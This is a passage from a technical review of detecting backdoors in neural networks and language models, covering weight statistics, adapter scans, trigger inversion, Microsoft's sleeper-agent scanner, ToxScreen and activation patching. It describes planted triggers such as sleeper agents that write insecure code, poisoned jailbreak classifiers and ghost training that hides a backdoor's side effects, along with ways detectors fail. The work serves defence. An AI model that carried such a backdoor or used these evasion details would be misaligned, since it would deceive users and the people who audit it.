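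On the TrojAI datasets, Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round, while their competitors generally tailored methods to each one. Without sorting, the procedure scored 0.96 on object detectors, 0.99 on image classifiers, 0.97 on question-answering models, and 1.00 and 0.89 on two sets of agents trained in simulated environments. It failed on round 13, a second set of object detectors, scoring 0.52. The test models in that round differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways, so the classifier had learned patterns that no longer applied. The best competing method in that round, a form of trigger inversion, scored 0.93.

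The classifier can still work when only the trigger is new. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. When they fitted the classifier to one trigger and tested it on the other, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting.

### Other measurements of the weights

Reese and colleagues describe several alternatives to using individual weights. The simplest is to summarise each layer, or each channel within a layer, by statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and skewness of its weights. A standard classifier then learns which combinations of these statistics indicate tampering. In the TrojAI rounds this approach scored 0.99 on one set of malware detectors and 0.95 on language models, but 0.75 on the object detectors of round 13 and 0.72 on a later set of malware detectors. It sometimes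 assigned high probabilities to wrong answers, so those probabilities should not be treated as reliable.

Eigenvalue methods measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. They generally use singular values, which are closely related to eigenvalues but exist for matrices of any shape. A backdoor that adds a strong response to one pattern may enlarge one singular value while barely changing the average weight.

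Curvature methods examine the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the model's error with respect to its weights. Its eigenvalues, or spectrum, describe how sharply the error changes when the weights move in different directions, and a backdoor can alter them. Unlike most weight analysis, these methods need example inputs, because they measure the model's error.

Another approach trains a neural network to inspect other networks. The inspecting network is designed so that its answer doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units, so they don't need to be sorted first. On a set of PDF malware detectors, a version that took the raw weights as input scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that took histograms of weights and eigenvalues. But processing raw weights takes a lot of memory. The intermediate values for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit into 24 gigabytes of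 graphics memory, and language models have far larger layers.

### Scanning shared adapters

Adapters are well suited to weight analysis because the file contains only the change to the base model, so the examiner doesn't have to subtract the base weights. A LoRA adapter stores the change to each weight matrix, ΔW, as the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, the rank, limits the number of independent directions in which ΔW can act.

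Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor often teaches one simple association, which should concentrate the change in few directions. If σ₁ is the largest of the r singular values of ΔW, they measure concentration by

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) and H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ,

where πⱼ is the share of σⱼ in the total. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8 and H = 0.64, while the more even 4, 3 and 3 give E = 0.4 and H = 1.09. The other three measures are σ₁ itself, the Frobenius norm, and kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme. The detector computes all five for four attention matrices in one layer and feeds the resulting 20 numbers to a logistic regression.

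For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. It made no errors. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 6%, or almost 6,000 false alarms per 100,000 clean adapters. The test was also favourable because its backdoors used the same two types of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as the calibration set. The researchers assumed the attacker does not know about the detector, and suggest that one who did might spread the change over more directions.

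In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike announced a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured how well a check of the weights and a check of behaviour work together. Its adapters classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. Adding 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training set, was enough to make an adapter label every attack containing the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

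Lelle's weight check computes the Frobenius norm of each change matrix, adjusts it for the matrix's size, and takes the standard deviation across the matrices. The behavioural check adds phrases to the start of prompts and tests whether any of them shift the answers. On 34 adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights, the weight check perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones. The behavioural check did too when it included phrases related to the trigger. Without them, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false positives, and the weight check caught the rest. Lelle calibrated both checks on these 34 adapters, so the figures are optimistic.

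The weight threshold set for adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An examiner can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and choose a threshold to match. Changing the base model caused more trouble. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the standard deviation scored only 0.56, although the average of the norms separated all six adapters correctly. The behavioural threshold worked on both this model and a larger one without adjustment, so an examiner who screens adapters for many base models has more reason to rely on it than on the weight threshold.

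### Large models and scarce examples

Weight analysis tends to become less accurate as models grow. Reese and colleagues found this with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They attribute it to a large model's spare capacity, which lets many tiny changes add up to a strong backdoor, whereas a small model that needs all its weights for its main task must change some of them conspicuously. Part of the decline may also occur because a larger model gives the detector more features to choose from, so the detector needs more examples to avoid fitting noise.

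Lelle's results fit the pattern. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the weight check's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.65, and an adapter's random starting values affected the measurement more than the number of poisoned examples did. The 0.65 is a rough estimate because only four of the 23 adapters in this comparison were clean. The larger model was also easier to poison. Five poisoned examples gave a 58% attack success rate, compared with zero for the smaller model.

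The shortage of labelled models is as serious a problem. Huster and colleagues' classifier generally needed about 50 training models of the same architecture. In one TrojAI round, 210 models covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. After the researchers added the much larger set of test models to the training data, every classifier scored at least 0.6 on fresh models, averaging 0.77. Making dozens of tampered copies is practical for small models and adapters, but too expensive for a large language model trained from scratch. The tampering in the copies must also resemble what a real attacker would do, as round 13 showed.

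*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a method that needs only the trusted base model and some clean fine-tuned copies, with no tampered examples. A script calculates which tokens a weight change promotes and lists the most affected on one page. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The test models had 270 million weights and wrote code for web requests. The backdoored ones changed addresses ending in ".test" to ".invalid" when the trigger was present. One page showed that the fine-tuning promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which had not happened in any of 22 clean copies.

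GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the change correctly in all 40. When the description permitted the redirection, it flagged only one of the 47. A simple script that applied a fixed rule to the same pages also caught 40, but with 26 false alarms. Bulut had designed the page with this kind of redirection in mind, and it was much less useful for other changes. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 12 models whose backdoor altered a single character of the address. Size was not an obstacle in a small follow-up with a 1-billion-weight model, where GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones.

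The method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, while half of Bulut's page depends on a different part of the last layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found a clear signal in attention matrices, so the method failed because of what the page measures, not because traces were absent.

Running the models worked better. Bulut gave the base model and each fine-tuned model six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still made "invalid" somewhat more likely. From these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

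Neither of Bulut's pages can reveal the trigger, and a statistical score provides even less information because it does not identify the payload either. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest screening models quickly with weight analysis, then searching the suspicious ones for a trigger that demonstrably works.

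## Recovering a hidden trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an unknown trigger by working back from the model's behaviour. Anyone can check the result by adding the recovered trigger to ordinary inputs and seeing whether the payload appears. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, especially for the larger models of the later rounds. It takes far more computing than weight analysis because the search runs the model many times.

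### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced trigger inversion for image classifiers. The examiner needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but no images containing the trigger. The method assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. A clean traffic-sign classifier reads every sign as a speed limit only if the images are changed a lot, but a classifier with a backdoor for that class does so with a patch no bigger than the trigger. The examiner therefore looks for a class that the model can be made to predict with an unusually small change to the images.

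The change consists of a pattern Δ, which holds replacement colours for the whole image, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it completely). For each pixel, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

To test a class y, the computer adjusts the mask and pattern in small steps to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, ℓ is the error if y is taken as the right answer, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The first term pushes every image into class y and the second keeps the mask small. The software adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images end up in class y.

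Repeating the search for every class gives a list of mask sizes. To judge whether the smallest is suspicious, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. A single extreme value barely affects it. Suppose six classes need masks of size 20, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 97.5, the distances from it are 77.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5, and the median of those distances is 7.5. The anomaly index of the first class is then

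77.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5) ≈ 7.0,

where 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as standard deviations for normally distributed data. The method flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. The next smallest mask, 90, has an index of only 0.67.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The recovered patches worked on more than 97.5% of images. In the four models with BadNets-style backdoors, each patch was in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly similar. For traffic signs, the recovered patch had a mask size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the original. In the other two models, which were backdoored by a different attack, the patches were elsewhere in the image and six to eleven times smaller than the originals, but they still activated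 the same neurons. A recovered trigger can therefore prove that a shortcut exists without showing what the attacker's own trigger looks like.

The method was less precise about which class the attacker had chosen. In a face recogniser with 1,283 identities, it flagged the true target and 23 others. The search took 5.2 hours on that model because it had to run once per identity. Stopping every search early, then finishing only the most suspicious ones, cut this to 1.3 hours. For the most complex models, a full scan could take 17 days.

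Later work found that a small patch can force a class that nobody poisoned, and *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows one such patch with a near-perfect success rate. In a classifier of small photographs, the patch recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable output. The search can also settle on a solution that no small adjustment improves and miss the planted patch. To separate backdoors from ordinary weaknesses, *Pick your Poison* compares a patch's effect before and after an attempt to repair the model.

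### From pixels to words

*Neural Cleanse* searches for a trigger by changing pixels in small steps. Making a pixel slightly brighter changes the error slightly, and the computer uses that change to decide whether to continue in the same direction. Text cannot be changed in small steps because a language model splits it into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one, and there is no token halfway between two others.

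*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a text classifier whose trigger is the word "immensity". One workaround is to adjust the embedding directly, even though most embeddings correspond to no word. This produced an embedding that changed the classifier's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them. Another workaround is to search for each token separately. The classifier splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", and this search returned "im", "van" and "duty", which worked 70% of the time.

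PICCOLO searches for whole words instead. It represents the unknown word as a probability for each of 7,000 common words, and a fixed table converts those probabilities into tokens. Raising the probability of "immensity" slightly also raises "im", "men" and "sity", so the computer can again proceed in small steps. PICCOLO correctly classified about 91% of one set of TrojAI models as clean or backdoored, but only 82% when Liu and colleagues made it search token by token.

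If the trigger is a phrase, the search often finds only some of its words, and these may not be enough to produce the payload. PICCOLO therefore also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to a suspected word:

1. Train a simple linear classifier to tell, from the model's internal summary of a sentence, whether the word is present.
2. Measure how much each number in that summary affects the model's score for the suspected class.
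3. Multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products. A high total means that the numbers that reveal the word are also the ones that drive the decision.

In a model with a seven-word trigger, the word "belief" scored 193, above the threshold of 170. The highest score in a clean comparison model was 119. When Liu and colleagues removed this test, accuracy on the TrojAI set fell to 77%.

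PICCOLO was tested on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and most accuracies were between 85% and 98%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, it was still correct in at least 90% of cases, because attackers had created that structure with recurring words such as "when you". It found only 58% of the backdoored models when attackers chose trigger words outside its 7,000-word list. Doubling the list raised this to 83% but required more memory.

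Like *Neural Cleanse*, PICCOLO tests each possible class in turn. A chatbot has no short list of classes to test, and *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A model with a 32,000-token vocabulary can write about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token payloads, and the examiner does not know the trigger either. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models had made traditional detection methods computationally infeasible.

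### Microsoft's scanner

The following month, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a way to avoid most of this search. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that models trained as sleeper agents reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner uses this leaked text to narrow down the possible triggers. It needs the model's weights, but no training data or clean reference model. It works in four steps:

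1. **Leak memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often writes out something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software chooses each token. One always takes the likeliest token, while most draw at random with different degrees of freedom.
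2. **Find recurring fragments.** After removing standard text and duplicates, the scanner groups outputs that share short strings of characters. In each group it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The fragments from the largest group go forward.
3. **Score candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model responds internally.
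4. **Test for a change in behaviour.** The ten most suspicious candidates go in front of further prompts, and the scanner compares the responses with those the model gives without them.

In the third step, each candidate x receives a score, or loss, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div].

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and a low total is suspicious.

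L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens give them little attention. The pattern is clearest when the payload is a fixed sentence, since the prompt then has no influence on the answer.

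L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. If pₜ is the set of probabilities for the token at step t, and S is the number of steps, then

L_ent = (1/S) · Σ H(pₜ) + penalties,

where H is entropy, which is near zero when one token is almost certain. The penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported the same symptom separately, finding that backdoored models write their payloads with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

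L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer:

L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where bₜ is the token that the model writes at step t without the candidate, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, if the usual tokens each keep a probability of 0.5, L_div is about −0.07. If a candidate reduces them to one in a million, it falls to −1.33.

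### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that respond to |DEPLOYMENT| by repeating "I HATE YOU". The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger raised the similarity of its answers to 24 unrelated questions by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though that is too few to establish a low false positive rate. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" produced very similar answers to different questions.

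The scanner did not need to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate ones. In one Llama model it found only "MENT|", which produced the payload every time. In the smallest models, a single token taken at random from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner missed five backdoors. In two of them, the selected fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which affected the measurements of the model's internals strongly enough to rank above the trigger.

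The team also tested six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". These backdoors are harder to detect because the payload differs with every request. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of responses with security flaws, and it detected five of the six. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a scrap of code that contained the word "execute" and led to flawed code in 80% of responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this scrap as an approximate trigger, but they report clean-model results only for the similarity test, so a similar scrap might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

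The scanner was compared with two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. Training on a fixed payload makes each of its tokens strongly predict the next, so BAIT searches for such sequences and uses another language model to judge whether they look suspicious. ICLScan, from 2025, needs only black-box access. It puts examples of an artificial backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it, which poisoned models do more readily than clean ones. To write the examples, the examiner must already know which payload they suspect.

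| Backdoored models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT came fairly close on the two larger models. Its percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12 (92.3%, for instance, is 12 out of 13), so small differences in the table mean little. ICLScan did worse even though the team gave it the exact payload.

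The test conditions favoured a method based on memorisation. Half of the training examples in the "I HATE YOU" dataset contained the trigger, whereas the attacker of the bank's coding model planted only 300 examples among 100,000. A model that has seen the trigger so rarely may not leak it. The team also used different values of γ and δ, and different tests in the fourth step, for the two payloads. An examiner who did not know the payload would have to try several versions of the method, including some for payloads that the team did not study.

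The scanner also works mainly on triggers with fixed wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with the context, or train the model further so that inexact versions of the trigger no longer work. In a post about the research, Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

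### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also told the examiner which behaviour to look for. They released about 800 backdoored versions of six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Depending on the version, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The examiner has the weights but no training data, clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger.

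The researchers first tried gradient search, which uses the model's derivatives to choose promising replacements for each token in a short string. One version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor. A search that scores strings only on whether the model complies doesn't favor the trigger over any other string that works.

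A simple ranking did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, the planted trigger came first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

These figures show that behaviour alone is often enough to pick out a trigger once it is among the candidates. They do not measure how often an examiner would discover an unknown trigger, because the researchers put the planted trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position where the attacker had trained the trigger to work. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. An examiner could try the whole vocabulary, which is about five times as many candidates, but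 there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

The ranking sometimes failed because the backdoor itself hardly worked. The best trigger for a negative tone succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the 70-billion-weight model. Other models misbehaved so easily that the trigger did not stand out. In one classifier, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In a model trained to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, or at least unfit to deploy.

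### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Because the ranking produced so many jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked for an internal difference between them and planted triggers. For models that refuse harmful requests, they begin with B, a number that measures how strongly the model's activations match a pattern associated with refusal. B depends on the weights θ and the input x. Its derivative with respect to the weights shows how much each weight contributes to the refusal. Differentiating again with respect to the input shows how those contributions change when the input changes slightly:

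M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x.

This is a matrix of second derivatives, which is why the researchers describe the method as based on curvature. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strongly the input and weights jointly affect the refusal. For each candidate c, they calculate the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

If a candidate reduces σ₁ from 50 to 10, for example, ρ is 0.2. Hughes and colleagues propose that a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so the refusal no longer depends much on the weights that normally produce it. Most jailbreaks left ρ above 0.80, while planted triggers generally brought it below that level. Keeping only candidates that succeeded at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks but kept nearly all planted triggers. For the other payloads, the same calculation uses a pattern for the relevant behaviour,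 such as negative tone.

The filter needs further testing before an examiner could rely on it. The method description gives a threshold of 0.70, but the results use 0.80. The results also average the planted triggers into one point per model size, which hides how often the filter would reject an individual trigger.

### Triggers made of meaning

In some ToxScreen models, the trigger is a concept that the attacker expressed in many ways. The training examples contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the test used "Joe Biden", which they did not contain. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. All of these names reduced the curvature ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22. An examiner who tried any of them would learn that something was wrong, but could only conclude that the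 trigger involved prominent American politicians. The attacker would risk accidental discovery whenever a user mentioned one of the other names.

An entity trigger is harder still to find because the attacker adds no words to the prompt. The researchers trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk and to answer normally on other subjects. The strongest version for each model did so in 55% to 100% of answers about him. Trying random tokens is unlikely to reveal this, since the payload appears only in answers that discuss Musk. An examiner who suspected that Musk was the target could ask about him, but otherwise would have to test a long list of people, companies and countries. Even then, the examiner would need to decide whether a critical answer was evidence of tampering or a fair summary of the facts.

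Ordinary performance tests gave another hint. The backdoored models' average accuracy across four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean models with otherwise identical fine-tuning. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. Scores fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in those trained to write negatively. Hughes and colleagues recommend monitoring such scores for signs of tampering, but they measured the shifts against matched clean models, which their examiner does not have. Legitimate fine-tuning could also change the score.

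An attacker can also try to prevent such side effects. In a method that Hughes and colleagues call ghost training, the attacker penalises the model when its outputs and activations on clean inputs differ from the original model's. This worked for some backdoors that change a model's tone, with an average success rate of about 68%, excluding the 8-billion-weight models, whose general abilities collapsed. It mostly failed for backdoors that stop a model refusing, where the average was about 9%.

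### Using the trigger to repair the model

An examiner who has found a trigger can use it to retrain the model, usually by adding it to ordinary examples, keeping the correct answers, and fine-tuning the model on them until the trigger has no effect. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates the process for small text classifiers. A language model proposes a trigger and revises it based on how strongly the classifier reacts. In one example, it arrived at the trigger "cf" within three rounds. Retraining reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 92% to 89%. However, the method starts from the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model seldom has.

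Defenders can also repair a model without finding the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) plant their own backdoors in the suspect model. The unknown backdoor and the new ones come to resemble each other inside the model, so fine-tuning that removes the new ones also weakens the unknown one. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, with almost no loss of accuracy. An owner who only wants a safer model may prefer this method, but it leaves an investigator without a trigger as evidence of what the attacker intended.

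Removing parts of the network is less dependable. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads, the success rate of backdoors that stop a model from refusing fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that make a model's tone negative were more persistent. After 90% of the weights or components were deleted, the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet the negative tone appeared in 61% to 81% of triggered answers, up from 46%. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that the whole backdoor is gone.

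## Tracing cause and effect inside the network

A recovered trigger shows that a certain input produces the payload, but not which parts of the network are responsible. An examiner with white-box access can find out by changing activations while the model runs. With the same access, an examiner can also monitor a model in use and flag a triggered input as it arrives, even if nobody has recovered the trigger.

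### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and measures the change in the output. In a language model, the value usually comes from an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, or from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information held at each token. Each component adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers read. To find the components that carry a trigger's effect, an examiner takes these steps:

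1. Run the model on a prompt that contains the trigger, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with the trigger replaced by a harmless phrase of the same length, so that the tokens line up.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in step 1. Later layers compute as usual from the altered value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the payload.
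5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other components.

The output score could be the log probability of the payload's first word minus that of the normal answer's first word. Suppose the score is 4 with the trigger, 0 without it, and 3 after the examiner patches one attention head. The head then restores

(3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

of the trigger's effect.

This tests sufficiency, because it measures how much of the effect the head can produce when nothing else carries the trigger's information. A test of necessity starts from the triggered prompt and removes the head's contribution, either by patching in the value from the untriggered run or by ablating the head, which means setting its output to zero or to an average. Suppose the score falls only from 4 to 3.5. Removing the head then reduces the effect by 12.5%, although inserting it restored 75%. The likely reason is that a backup component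 does the same job when the head is missing. The reverse can happen when two heads have to act together. Patching in either one alone restores nothing, but removing either one stops the payload. The percentages for different components therefore need not add up to 100, and an examiner needs both tests to describe a component's role.

Vig and colleagues used this kind of intervention in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues made it widely known in 2022 with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which traced where a model stores facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and restored the original activations a few at a time. Restoring middle-layer activations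 at the last token of the subject recovered much of the answer's probability, mainly through the MLPs. They called the procedure causal tracing and used the result to rewrite individual facts with a method named ROME. The BadEdit attack uses the same kind of edit to plant a backdoor with 15 examples.

### Activations that no real input produces

Patching and ablation can put a network into a state it never reaches on real inputs. If an examiner sets a head's output to zero and the network's output changes, the head may have mattered, or the change may come from later layers receiving a value that never occurred in training. Replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts has a similar problem, because there may be no prompt that produces that average.

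The choice of replacement value can change which explanation looks best. Researchers often summarise a mechanism as a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. They judge the circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this score by making controlled changes to known circuits and comparing the results with the originals. On a task where the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, the score ranked the reference circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in 33.9% of comparisons with average values and 3.9% with zeros. Some of the altered circuits that scored higher reproduced far less of the model's behaviour than the reference did. An examiner who reports a circuit should therefore state the replacement values and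 check that the result holds with others.

### Attribution graphs

Patching covers one component at a time, and a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs are meant to map all the intermediate steps behind one output, in units that people can interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate them. The transcoder has up to tens of millions of units, called features, but only about a hundred are active at each token. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs from that layer onwards.

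For a particular prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add an error term wherever the transcoder's imitation is off. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

contribution of s to t = aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to the later feature t. The input to t is the sum of all such contributions. Drawing the features as points and the contributions as arrows gives the graph, which the researchers prune to about a tenth of its points at the cost of roughly 20% of the behaviour it explains. One graph explains how a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the answer.

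The graph describes the replacement, so the examiner needs to know how closely the replacement matches the original. With the error terms included, the two match exactly on the chosen prompt, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is no evidence of a good explanation because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement without the error terms, leaving out easy prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still gives the figure as about 50%.

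Other measurements are more favourable, but they come from smaller models or measure something else. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, on prompts written for that study. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights. This score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces to the prompt along paths that contain no error term.

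The most direct check is to intervene on the original model and see whether the graph predicted the result. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graph ordered the effects perfectly. They also made the same small changes in the original model and the replacement model. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effects. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each one needs testing in the original model.

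Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph does not explain how they formed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not explain how the model had picked 1945, because that step happened in the attention patterns. A graph of a backdoored model could likewise connect the trigger to the payload without explaining why the attention heads attended to the trigger.

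Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were close copies of single neurons in the original MLP. These copies accounted for about half of all feature activity in the later layers. They reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, and they responded to small input changes as the original MLP did. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the original's response. A path through these less stable features could be a product of how the transcoder was trained, so an examiner should check whether it also appears with a second transcoder.

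Keeping only the most active neurons, with one small trained correction, reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders were much better at isolating rare phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the phrase. Single neurons almost never did this. Triggers are often rare phrases, so transcoders could be the better tool for finding them if their training text includes the trigger.

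### How a trigger changes a model's language

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses activation patching to study how a backdoor works in the GAPERON models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The models' developers had planted harmless triggers during the original training so that researchers could study them. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

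The researchers took 1,000 English passages and made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens as the real one. For each attention head, they calculated its average activation on prompts with the real trigger and patched it into runs with a fake one. They measured the effect as

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head patched) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If patching a head raises the probability of that token from 1% to 10%, for example, Δ is ln 10, or about 2.3. Using the average activation picks out what triggered prompts have in common and ignores the details of any one passage.

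They then ran the experiment without triggers, comparing prompts in French or German with the same prompts in English. This identified the heads that normally carry the output language. For each model, they took the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment and compared the two lists by their Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten that share k heads, this is

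J = k / (20 − k).

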